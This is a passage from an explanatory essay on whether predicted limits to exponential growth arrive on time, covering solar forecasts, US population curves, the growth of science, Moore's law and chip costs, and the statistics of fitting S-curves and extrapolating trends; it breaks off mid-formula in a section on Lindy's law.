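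The agency projected that solar additions would stay flat, which put solar power's inflection point at the time of the forecast, and it did the same a year later.

The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts solar additions in 2025 at more than 600 GW, 12 per cent more than in 2024, and total capacity at about 2,800 GW. Other counts of additions range from the International Renewable Energy Agency's 511 GW (pv magazine Australia, *Global solar additions reached record 511 GW in 2025, says IRENA*, 2026) to the research group Ember's 647 GW (TaiyangNews, *Global Solar Additions Totaled A Record 647 GW In 2025*). On any of these counts, additions were at least five times the projected 100 GW a year. The world had about 500 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2018, and at the projected rate it would have reached 2,800 GW in about 2041.

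Koomey thinks this happened because the agency treated government policy as almost the only thing that drives solar power. But solar panels are mass-produced, and their cost has fallen by 20 to 25 per cent with each doubling of the total ever made. Even in the flat scenario, the total would have grown from about 500 GW to 2,500 GW in twenty years. That is 2.3 doublings, enough to make panels 40 to 50 per cent cheaper, yet annual sales in the scenario did not rise. Koomey also suspects that the agency's model contained arbitrary caps on wind and solar power. He and his colleagues had found such caps in the American government's energy model, where the caps held wind power back even when the modellers assumed a high carbon tax.

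The IEA defends its scenarios by saying that they are not forecasts. Each one shows what would follow from a stated set of policies, and the main scenario in those years assumed that governments would renew existing policies but hardly strengthen them. Governments did strengthen them, so the defence is fair, but it can't explain most of the error. The agency also published a scenario with much more ambitious policies, and by Koomey's reading, yearly additions in that scenario only doubled by 2040, to about 200 GW. The world installed about three times that amount in 2025.

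Companies that did make forecasts also underestimated solar growth. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW through 2024. Installations passed that level within about two years. BloombergNEF, another research firm, admitted that its forecasts had almost always been close to the actual figure or well below it. These firms didn't assume that policy would stay constant, so their common mistake seems to have been underestimating how much falling costs would raise demand.

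The agency has since become much more optimistic about solar power. Evans and Viisainen (2024), in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*, found that solar generation quadrupled by 2030 in its 2024 *Outlook*. The agency also publishes forecasts, separately from the *Outlook*'s scenarios. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the agency forecast nearly 600 GW of additions for 2025. This was accurate, but the agency made the forecast in October of that year. The same forecast shows additions falling slightly between 2026 and 2028 because of slowdowns in China and the United States. In the 2025 *Outlook*, according to pv magazine, additions stay at about their 2024 level if governments adopt no new policies, largely because grids struggle to absorb more solar power.

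That forecast is also flat, but it could be right. China installed about 60 per cent of the world's new solar capacity in 2025, and its developers rushed to build in the first half of the year before a less generous payment scheme began. According to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), solar panels produced about 2,800 terawatt-hours in 2025, roughly as much as nuclear power and over 8 per cent of the world's electricity. Output had more than doubled in three years. At that pace, it would equal all of today's electricity generation in about eleven years, so growth has to slow by then unless people use far more electricity.

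### The population of the United States

The biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed tried to forecast a ceiling directly. Pearl and Reed (1920), in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, fitted a logistic curve to the census counts from 1790 to 1910. In its final form the curve was

population in millions = 197.27 ÷ (1 + 67.32e^(−0.0313x))

where x is the number of years since 1780. The ceiling is 197.27 million. The inflection point, at half that number, falls in 1914, so Pearl and Reed thought that the country had just passed its period of fastest growth.

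Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, checked the forecast against the next three censuses. It was 1.6 per cent too high for 1920, almost exact for 1930 and 3.7 per cent too high for 1940. They then fitted a second curve to all the data up to 1940, which lowered the ceiling to 184 million. They did not know which curve would predict better and hoped to report on this in 1950.

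| Year | First curve, millions | Second curve, millions | Census count, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | – | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | – | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | – | 131.4 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |
| 2020 | 190.3 | 178.8 | 331.4 |

The population passed the first ceiling in the late 1960s and is now more than 340 million, over 70 per cent above it. The second curve was fitted to more data but was less accurate. Growth also did not peak at the predicted inflection point of 1914, since the country gained 14 million people in the 1910s, 28 million in the 1950s and 32 million in the 1990s.

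Pearl and Reed had always said that a population would follow its curve only if nothing seriously changed the conditions under which it had been growing, including economic and social ones. Those conditions changed when birth rates rose after the Second World War, people lived longer, and Congress opened the country to more immigrants in 1965. The caveat was sensible, but it left the forecast with little content, because Pearl and Reed could not tell in advance whether conditions would hold. Their formula does not include food, land, births or migration, and they inferred the ceiling entirely from how growth had slowed by 1910.

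Pearl also set limits for world population that proved too low. Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?* recounts that he put the limit at 2 billion people, which the world had passed by 1930. He then drew a new curve that, according to Time's *Flattened Population*, would flatten at 2.6 billion in about 160 years. The world passed that figure in the early 1950s and now has more than 8 billion people.

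Texas A&M's *U.S. Population Data*, a set of teaching material, repeats the exercise by fitting a logistic curve to the American censuses from 1790 to 2000, and gets a ceiling of 442.5 million. The method gives no reason to think this ceiling is more reliable than the earlier two.

### The growth of science

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the physicist turned historian Derek de Solla Price counted journals, papers and scientists, and found that science had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the seventeenth century, growing about a hundred-thousandfold. That June, the New York Review of Books summarized the problem this growth posed: scientific workers already made up about 2 per cent of the labour force, and research took a similar share of national income.

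Price concluded that science could not grow another hundredfold. If it did, he wrote, there would be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population", and they would cost twice as much money as there was. A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or between 66 and 100 years, so Price put "scientific doomsday" less than a century away, in a passage that Today in Science History reproduces. By "doomsday" he meant the date at which the trend would become absurd, so growth had to slow well before then. Pendlebury, in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, quotes him as writing more tentatively that "perhaps" growth had already slowed and was about to stop. Price also thought that a new S-curve might start from the top of the old one.

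The number of papers has kept growing at nearly the old rate. *Growth rates of modern science* (2020) gives a doubling time after 1945 of 12.9 years in the physical and technical sciences and 14.8 years in the life sciences. According to *The strain on scientific publishing* (2023), the two main databases indexed about 47 per cent more articles in 2022 than in 2016, a rate that doubles the number every eleven years. Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Is More Science Really Less Science?*, count 3.5 million papers a year in science, technology and medicine and call Price's prediction "strikingly false".

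Price may have predicted a limit too early because he overlooked the spread of universities. In 1950 a little over 1 per cent of the world's young people were in higher education, and by 2020 about 40 per cent were. Teaching these students helps pay for research, because universities employ the same people to do both. The number of universities and colleges that publish scientific papers rose from 260 to about 41,000 over the same period. Scientists also began to collaborate across borders, which let them share equipment and expertise. International teams wrote 1 per cent of papers in 1950 and 26 per cent in 2020.

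In *The Big Crunch* (1994), the physicist David Goodstein used different figures to argue the opposite, that Price had been right and that exponential growth in science had ended in about 1970. American universities awarded about 10 physics doctorates in 1900, 100 in 1930 and 1,000 in 1970. The trend pointed to 10,000 a year by the mid-1990s, but the number had stayed at around 1,000. Price's graph of scientific journals pointed to a million by 2000, but Goodstein counted only 40,000.

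The comparison of journals is not quite fair, because Price plotted all the journals ever founded, while Goodstein counted only those that still existed. But the data of Baker and colleagues also show a slowdown. The number of mainstream journals doubled about every 10 years between 1950 and 1980, then about every 27 years over the next three decades. Journals began to publish more papers each.

Price's argument was strongest for people and money, since neither can exceed 100 per cent of the total. Here he was closer to the truth. The United States now spends about 3.5 per cent of its output on research and development. If spending had gone on doubling even every 15 years since 1963, the share would be at least 6 per cent. *The strain on scientific publishing* finds that the number of working scientists has lately grown little, if at all, while each of them writes, reviews and edits more.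 Papers could therefore keep multiplying after the growth of some inputs had slowed, because more countries joined in and scientists published more. (Whether a paper today adds as much to knowledge as one did in 1963 is a separate dispute.)

### Why neither list gives a frequency

Astral Codex Ten's essay on S-curves includes a mock ranking of forecasts that predicted too early that a trend would level off. A forecast about AI comes first, and solar power forecasts come second. Third are United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline about to level off while it continued. The list can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts fail, because it includes only failures.

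The four forecasts in this section are memorable cases, as are the plateaus in lighting, airspeed, nuclear power and oil, so they don't show how often predicted limits arrive on time. People remember the SR-71 because its record has stood for fifty years, and Hoekstra's graph because its forecast lines are so far from the real curve. If forecasters had predicted 200 plateaus and 180 had arrived on time, the 20 failures would still make a longer list than the one in the essay. If only 20 had arrived on time, those successes would make an equally impressive list for the other side.

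Cases are also hard to count. The *World Energy Outlook* was wrong about solar power in edition after edition, but the agency was largely repeating one mistake, so these shouldn't count as twenty independent failures. Other mistakes are never discovered. If a company believes in a false limit and moves its money to a rival technology, the old one stops improving and the forecast looks correct. This didn't happen with optical lithography because enough firms kept working on it.

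Some predictions can count as failures or successes, depending on the measure and the date. Price was wrong about papers but at least partly right about scientists and money. Hubbert's forecast looked excellent in 2008 and poor in 2018. Estimating how often predicted limits arrive on time requires setting the measure and deadline first, and choosing technologies without knowing how their curves turned out, as researchers who use systematic samples try to do.

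## How has computing kept growing for so long?

People who think exponential growth can last usually point to computing. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for more than half a century, despite many predictions that it would stop. Much of this increase came from printing finer features on the chips. Computing also shows that overall growth can continue after one source of it stops, because chips improved in several ways at once and some of those improvements leveled off.

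### What Moore predicted

In 1965, integrated circuits, which combine many electronic components on one piece of silicon, were only a few years old, and many customers still preferred to buy separate transistors and wire them together. Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, argued in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that customers would switch to the new chips because they would be cheap.

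Putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each one, because they share the cost of the silicon and its package. But a more complex circuit is more likely to contain a fault, and beyond a certain point the maker throws away so many chips that the cost per component rises again. So at any time, a certain number of components per chip minimizes the cost per component. That number was about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965. Moore estimated that it had doubled roughly every year and saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

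Moore's trend line went through only five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. But he also looked for physical obstacles, which Pearl and Reed had not done for population. He calculated that the printing methods of the time could fit 65,000 components on about a quarter of a square inch.

Ten years later the forecast had proved about right, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, worked out where the growth had come from. Since 1959, the largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines had fit about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these explain a 640-fold increase in components per chip, but the full increase was about 65,000-fold. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", mainly ways of wasting less space between components.

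Moore thought that engineers had almost run out of ways to pack components more closely. The densest chip of 1975, a type of memory called a charge-coupled device, had hardly any gaps between its components, and better packing could fit at most four times as many. He expected chips to keep getting larger and their lines finer, so he predicted that the number of components per chip would keep growing, but more slowly, doubling every two years by about 1980. Most people now mean this slower rate when they refer to Moore's law.

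Growth slowed sooner than Moore expected. His calculation had implied an immediate slowdown, but *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995) explains that he allowed five more years of fast growth because he knew that Intel, the company he had co-founded, was about to launch bigger charge-coupled memories. Intel never sold them because engineers discovered that radiation from the packaging material could erase the data, so his original calculation was more accurate than his forecast.

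### Why clock speeds levelled off

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster, and packing more of them onto a chip did not have to make it much hotter. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. A chip uses most of its power to charge and discharge its circuits as the transistors switch, and for each transistor

power ≈ C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance (the charge needed per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed, the number of cycles per second. Suppose engineers divide every dimension and the voltage by 1.4. Then C falls by a factor of 1.4 and V² by a factor of 2, while f can rise by a factor of 1.4 because a smaller transistor switches sooner. The power per transistor halves. Each transistor also takes up half the area, so the same chip can hold twice as many, all running 40 per cent faster, for the same total power. Bohr (2007),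 in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper*, recalls that the industry used these rules as its roadmap.

But the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor is a switch, and at a lower voltage it has to turn on more easily. A switch that turns on more easily also leaks more current when it is off, and this leakage rises exponentially. Operating voltages fell from 5 volts before 1990 to about 1 volt, then almost stopped falling. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) describes how current also leaked through the insulating layer that controls the transistor once that layer was less than seven atoms thick.

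If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink no longer reduces the power per transistor, because capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 while clock speed rises by the same factor. Since there are twice as many transistors in the same area, the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation. Even at a constant clock speed it rises by 40 per cent, so designers also began to slow down or switch off parts of a chip when the chip got too hot.

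In 2004, Intel sold a Pentium 4 processor that ran at 3.8 gigahertz (GHz, billion cycles per second). Processors have stayed near 4 GHz since about 2005, according to a Wikipedia passage quoted in *Dennard scaling* (jpluimers, 2025). The fastest desktop chips now reach about 6 GHz in short bursts. In the late 1990s, clock speeds nearly doubled every two years. At that pace, they would have reached about 4,000 GHz by 2024.

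The number of transistors kept growing. In 2007 chip makers began making the insulating layer from a material that could be thicker without weakening the switch, so transistors could keep shrinking. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. A slower core can run at a lower voltage, and power depends on the square of the voltage. Two cores at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed, and if the slower speed allows a 30 per cent lower voltage, the pair uses about half the power.

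Graphics processors have thousands of simple arithmetic units working in parallel. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors, 640 times as many as the Pentium 4 of 2004, but its clock runs at about half the speed. The transistor count doubled about every two years between them, although the two chips do different jobs and the H100 is about seven times larger.

Whether progress in computing slowed in 2005 depends on the program. Programs in which each step needs the result of the previous one gain almost nothing from extra cores, and progress on them slowed considerably. Graphics and neural network training split easily into parallel parts and kept getting faster. This is one reason people disagree about when Moore's law ended. The Shape of Code suggests 2014, when transistor shrinking slowed, and mentions that others prefer 2010, while a reader replied that it was 2005.

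### One S-curve after another

According to a popular theory, technologies follow one S-curve after another. The consultant Richard Foster set it out in a 1986 book, which MIT OpenCourseWare summarizes in lecture notes on innovation. Foster plotted performance against effort rather than time. A new technology improves slowly while people learn how to use it, then quickly, and then slowly again as returns diminish. By then another technology may have started its own curve, which begins lower and ends higher. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the cost of reading DNA, applies this idea to computing and treats Moore's law as the sum of many overlapping S-curves.

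Successive S-curves add up to an exponential only if new ones keep arriving at regular intervals. Suppose a new technology appears every ten years, each with a performance ceiling ten times higher than the last. Performance then rises tenfold per decade. If the next two technologies take 20 and then 40 years to arrive, growth slows, even though each is still a tenfold improvement. The theory doesn't predict when the next technology will arrive or how good it will be.

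Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, looked for separate S-curves in the density of Intel's processors from 1959 to 2013 and found six waves. In each one, density rose at least tenfold within about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. Anyone who judged Moore's law during one of the flat stretches could easily have thought it was over. (A curve with six waves has many adjustable numbers, so it would fit most bumpy data fairly well.)

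The business scholar Clayton Christensen examined Foster's theory in the disk-drive industry and found that it worked better for the industry as a whole than for individual firms. Some firms improved a component well beyond the level of performance at which their rivals had given up on it. Like Henderson, he warned that a forecast of a technology's maturity can be self-fulfilling.

Christensen's second paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), found that new firms had the advantage when they arranged existing parts into a different kind of product, such as a smaller drive. Small drives held less data than large ones, so they would have looked like a step backwards on a graph of capacity, but people bought them because they fitted into desktop and portable computers. Similarly, the H100 would rank below the Pentium 4 on a graph of clock speeds.

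Sood and Tellis, two marketing researchers, tested the theory more broadly, on 14 technologies in four markets, and found that most did not follow a single S-curve. Performance typically stayed flat for years and then jumped. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, stagnated and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, but after almost 20 years they improved enough to retake the lead. *The Myth of S-Curves*, published in Effective Executive, also describes several technologies with more than one S-curve, so growth can restart after a long pause.

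*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) turned this pattern of jumps and plateaus into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. The study compared it with other models, including Moore's law and a standard S-curve, on 25 technologies in six markets. Step And Wait predicted better, and Moore's law did not hold across the markets. Given these results, a plateau is weak evidence that a technology has reached its ceiling, although the next jump may take decades.

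Gains from what Moore called "cleverness" also resumed. In the 2010s, transistor density nearly doubled every two years, though finer patterns alone would have raised it by only about 56 per cent. Much of the difference came from standing part of the transistor upright, like a fin, and from stacking electrical contacts on top of transistors instead of beside them. Moore was right that the methods of 1975 were nearly exhausted, but engineers later found others.

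### Does the overall curve flatten too?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that new technologies will keep computing growing exponentially. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted how many calculations per second a thousand dollars could buy, starting with the calculating machines of about 1900. The trend runs through five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last of these. Kurzweil claims that when one technology nears its limits, the pressure to find a successor grows, and engineers can use existing computers to design better ones. By his figures, computing power per dollar doubled every three years in the early twentieth century and every year by about 2000.

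Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to come next, and they have in memory chips. Some flash memory now stacks more than 300 layers of storage cells. Processors are still mostly flat, partly because heat is hard to remove from the inner layers.

The physicist Theodore Modis replied in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that no exponential lasts and that the overall curve is an S-curve. A series of small S-curves can together form a larger one, which rises faster and faster until its midpoint and then more and more slowly. Modis had compiled a list of turning points from the Big Bang to the internet, which Kurzweil used as evidence that change was accelerating. Modis found that a logistic (S-shaped) curve also fitted the list and put the present near the midpoint, where change is fastest.

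Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy ultimately limit computing, so Modis's general principle that growth reaches a limit does not refute him. The claim that we are near the midpoint of that growth would refute him, but it depends on which events count as turning points, and there is no objective way to decide whether farming and the internet were steps of equal size.

Kurzweil doesn't have much evidence either. His five technologies give only four transitions, and the last, from separate transistors to integrated circuits, happened in the 1960s. Growth since then has come from improving integrated circuits, not from replacing them. I think the record supports a more modest claim, that one technology can have far more room for improvement than its users expect.

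### How much effort the growth takes

Computing has also kept growing because the industry puts far more work into it than it used to. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the increase. They start from a simple relationship:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

They assumed a steady growth rate of 35 per cent a year since 1971, compounded continuously, which gives a doubling every two years. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers by the average pay of American men with a university degree, which gives the number that the money could have hired. That number grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity fell 18-fold, or by 6.8 per cent a year.

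The estimate depends on whose spending counts. Many chip firms also do research on other things, and when the economists scaled each firm's spending by the share of its patents that were for semiconductors, the increase was 8-fold. Counting only Intel gives 347-fold, but Intel was three years old in 1971 and accounted for 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending, so this figure largely reflects Intel's own growth. Each doubling needed more research than the last, but that may be because some companies got worse at research, not because ideas became harder to find. The spending figures can't rule out this possibility, which was raised on the blog Nintil.

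Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as the normal case. By its estimate, chip density has increased 32 million-fold since the early 1970s. Each new doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people. Researchers became vastly more productive if we count density added instead of percentage growth. On the assumptions Bloom and colleagues use in their study, density rose about 3 million-fold from 1971 to 2014, and each researcher in 2014 added roughly 165,000 times as much density per year as one in 1971. They concede part of this, writing that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title.

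Still, exponential growth that needs ever more research may not last if the research stops growing. The 18-fold increase was spread over 21.5 doublings, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If the industry now kept its research effort constant while the work needed for each doubling kept rising at that rate, and the next doubling took two years, the one after would take 2.3 years, and so on. Five doublings would take 13 years instead of 10, and ten would take 39 instead of 20. Density would keep rising without a ceiling, but no longer exponentially. The American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020) notes that the same applies to the whole economy, where slower growth in research would mean slower growth in output.

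At 6.8 per cent a year, research effort doubles about every ten years. That is much faster than the workforce grows, so it can't continue indefinitely. Moore was already worried about money in 1995. Chip sales were about 0.1 per cent of world output in 1986, and he calculated that if the trend continued, they would reach 1 per cent by about 2005, 10 per cent by 2025 and all of it by the middle of the century. He concluded that sales growth had to slow soon, and it did. Chip sales were about 0.6 per cent of world output in 2024.

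Meanwhile, costs kept rising. A typical production machine cost about $12,000 when Intel opened in 1968, and Moore expected the price to reach $12 million within a few years of his 1995 paper. *The real cost of sequencing* cites a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* argues that unsustainable growth in research spending must explain much of the recent slowdown in the growth of computing power.

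### Density and cost in 2025 and 2026

The lengths that name recent chip generations are only labels, as with the 14-nanometre chips, so density is a better guide. The website Live in the Future has compiled rough estimates for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips:

| Generation | Year | Transistors per mm², millions | Price per wafer | Cost per billion transistors |
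|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 15 | $3,000 | $2.77 |
| 16 nm | 2014 | 29 | $4,600 | $2.25 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 91 | $10,000 | $1.55 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 171 | $16,000 | $1.32 |
| 3 nm | 2022 | 292 | $20,000 | $0.97 |
| 2 nm | 2025 | 359 | $30,000 | $1.18 |

Density is still rising, but more slowly. It roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025 on these figures, and the step from 3 nm to 2 nm added only 23 per cent in three years. The costs are for a wafer with no wasted area and no faulty chips, so real costs are higher.

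It is less clear whether the cost per transistor has started to rise. The increase in the last row depends on a wafer price of $30,000, which the trade website Design & Reuse takes from media reports. PhoneArena's *Great news for phone buyers* reports that 2 nm wafers will cost 10 to 20 per cent more than 3 nm ones, or $22,000 to $24,000. At those prices, a billion transistors would cost 87 to 95 cents, slightly less than in the previous generation.

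Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, is more confident that costs are rising. His model estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 in TSMC's 5 nm generation and about $11 in A16, the generation after 2 nm, including the cost of chips that fail. He stresses that the direction is more certain than the amounts. Outsiders can't check the model because it is proprietary, but the reported prices for A16 also suggest an increase. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* cites a price of up to $45,000 per wafer, 50 per cent more than its figure for 2 nm, while TSMC advertises a density gain of no more than about 10 per cent. If both figures are right, each transistor will cost about a third more.

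Moore's 1965 forecast was about the number of components per chip at which each component cost the least. If transistors now cost more on the newest chips than on the previous generation, that number has stopped rising, and Moore's law in its original sense has ended even though chips are still getting denser. Chip makers can continue because some buyers will pay extra for faster and more efficient chips. Bajarin thinks progress would have slowed drastically by now if AI companies had not been willing to pay.

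## Can the ceiling be predicted from the early part of the curve?

In 1975 Moore predicted slower growth by working out how much more closely engineers could pack components together. Pearl and Reed had no such calculation for the American population, so they inferred its ceiling from the shape of the curve. Their approach needs only past data, but early data contain very little information about a ceiling.

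Three hypothetical quantities start at 1 and would each double every year without a ceiling. One has no ceiling, so it grows exponentially. The other two follow logistic curves with ceilings of 1,000 and 100.

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

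After t years, the exponential exceeds a logistic curve with ceiling K by a fraction (2^t − 1)/K of the logistic value. At three years the gap is 7 per cent for a ceiling of 100 and 0.7 per cent for a ceiling of 1,000. At ten years the exponential is eleven times as high as the curve with a ceiling of 100.

Measurement error can easily hide a gap of a few per cent. Suppose the true ceiling is 1,000, and a forecaster knows the starting value and the initial growth rate exactly. She takes one reading that is 10 per cent off and solves the logistic equation for the ceiling.

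| Years | Share of ceiling reached | Estimate if the reading is 10% too low | Estimate if the reading is 10% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 59 | no ceiling |
| 5 | 3% | 213 | no ceiling |
| 7 | 11% | 504 | about 5,200 |
| 10 | 51% | 820 | about 1,220 |

For small errors, the percentage error in the ceiling is roughly the percentage error in the reading divided by the share of the ceiling reached. So a 1 per cent error at 1 per cent of the ceiling distorts the estimate about as much as a 10 per cent error at 10 per cent of it.

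More readings help, because their errors partly cancel out. But a real forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate, and a slightly slower exponential looks much like an S-curve at first. An exponential that doubles every 12.4 months stays within 2 per cent of the lowest S-curve for the first three years. After ten years, the exponential has reached about 820 and the S-curve 91.

### How accurate fitted ceilings are

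Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data, varying the size of the errors and how much of the curve the data covered. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent, the fitted ceiling will be less than 20 per cent off, with 90 per cent confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the confidence as 95 per cent.

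An error of twenty per cent is quite good, but requiring half of the curve is demanding. By that point, the curve has reached its inflection point and the yearly gains are about to shrink. Anyone who fits an S-curve to AI data has to assume that AI is already about that far along, or accept a much larger error.

Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. According to Modis, fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow, and noisier data make this worse. He compensates by fitting several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low ten years later. He replied to critics, correctly, that this was within the expected error, but the forecast was still too low despite his adjustment.

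The 20 per cent rule assumes that the quantity follows a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling. Pearl and Reed had roughly the data that the rule requires, since the population in 1910 was about 47 per cent of the ceiling they predicted and census counts are usually accurate to within a few per cent. Yet the population went far above that ceiling, which errors in the census can't explain. The ceiling moved, and simulations with a fixed ceiling can't show how often that happens.

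Modis accepts that a forecaster needs some reason to expect an S-curve. The best reason is that something multiplies and competes for a limited resource, as rabbits do in a fenced field. Without that, he allows an S-curve if the data already fit a large section of one, but early forecasts can't meet this condition. The forecaster must also decide what to plot. Modis fitted S-curves to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and to its total revenue since the company began, and got very different forecasts. The choice between them depends on whether Microsoft is a passing phenomenon or here to stay, which is largely what the forecast was meant to determine.

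### Extending the trend instead

A forecaster can also ignore the ceiling, extend the exponential trend and measure how wrong the forecasts usually are. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) did this for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. It measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, such as a transistor. The data for each technology covered 10 to 39 years.

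They tested the forecasts by hindcasting. For each year in a series, they fitted a formula to only the earlier data and compared its predictions with the later costs. One formula was a generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of the total ever produced, as it has for solar panels. They also tried four variants and dropped one because it predicted badly despite fitting the past well.

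The remaining five formulas performed about equally well on 37,745 forecast errors, with Wright's law slightly ahead. Nagy and colleagues report that the error grows by 2.5 per cent a year, but this figure refers to the square root of the error on a logarithmic scale. In ordinary terms, a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. For example, they used solar data up to 2009 to predict that electricity from household panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

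Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why the errors grow. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: every year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. A forecaster estimates the average from the last m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. The expected squared error is then proportional to

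τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from future shocks, which would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the true trend. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the slope slightly wrong, which causes a larger error with each year of the projection. With five yearly changes of data, the two terms add up to 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. With sixteen changes, the twenty-year figure falls to 45.

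Farmer and Lafond checked this with 6,391 hindcasts on 53 technologies, up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind. Forecasts based on a longer history were more accurate, which suggests that the underlying rates of progress were fairly stable. At long horizons, progress was only slightly slower than forecast, and up to eleven years ahead the difference could have been chance. The difference should have been much larger if exponential trends usually flattened within twenty years.

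Knowing how much of a technology people will make hardly improves these forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law only slightly outperforms Moore's and that the two usually err in the same direction by a similar amount. This is because production tends to grow exponentially. If cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of the total produced, and the total doubles every three years, cost also falls by 20 per cent every three years. If production levelled off, Wright's law implies that progress would slow, while Moore's law implies that it would carry on. Nagy and colleagues point out that their database has too few technologies whose production stopped growing exponentially to settle which is right, so their evidence is weakest for the situation that matters most when a technology nears a ceiling.

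The samples also favour technologies that kept improving. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the whole series, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and petrol. They explained that they wanted to study technologies that improve, but a forecaster in the middle of such a series would not have known which ones to leave out. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find, but required at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production, which excludes a product that failed after three years. The two studies share much of their data, so neither independently confirms the other.

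Chemicals make up 39 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, and many of those series end abruptly because they come from a book published in 1972. That cut-off didn't depend on whether the chemicals kept getting cheaper, so it doesn't select for success in the same way. But those series stop just before the 1973 oil crisis, which raised the price of the raw material for many of the chemicals.

Most of these trends were also slow. A cost that falls by about 7 per cent a year halves only twice in twenty years, while a quantity that doubles every four months doubles sixty times. It is therefore much easier for a slow trend to continue for two decades. Farmer and Lafond also found that yearly fluctuations were larger for technologies that improved faster, so forecasts for fast trends have wider margins of error.

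Costs may be easier to extrapolate than quantities. Farmer and Lafond thought that production was more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential, but they did calculate that solar energy would meet 20 per cent of the world's energy consumption by 2027 if its growth continued. They compared this with an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels would generate 16 per cent of electricity in 2050. Panels supplied a little over 8 per cent of electricity in 2025, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so the extrapolation will be far too high. Solar output is still growing quickly, so the agency's figure will probably be far too low.

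### Lindy's law

Suppose a forecaster doesn't trust any model and knows only how long a trend has lasted. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the default should then be Lindy's law, which says that the trend will last about as long again. (Lindy's was a New York delicatessen where comedians met to pick over the latest shows.) In its usual form, a trend that has lasted t years has a chance of

t/(t + s)

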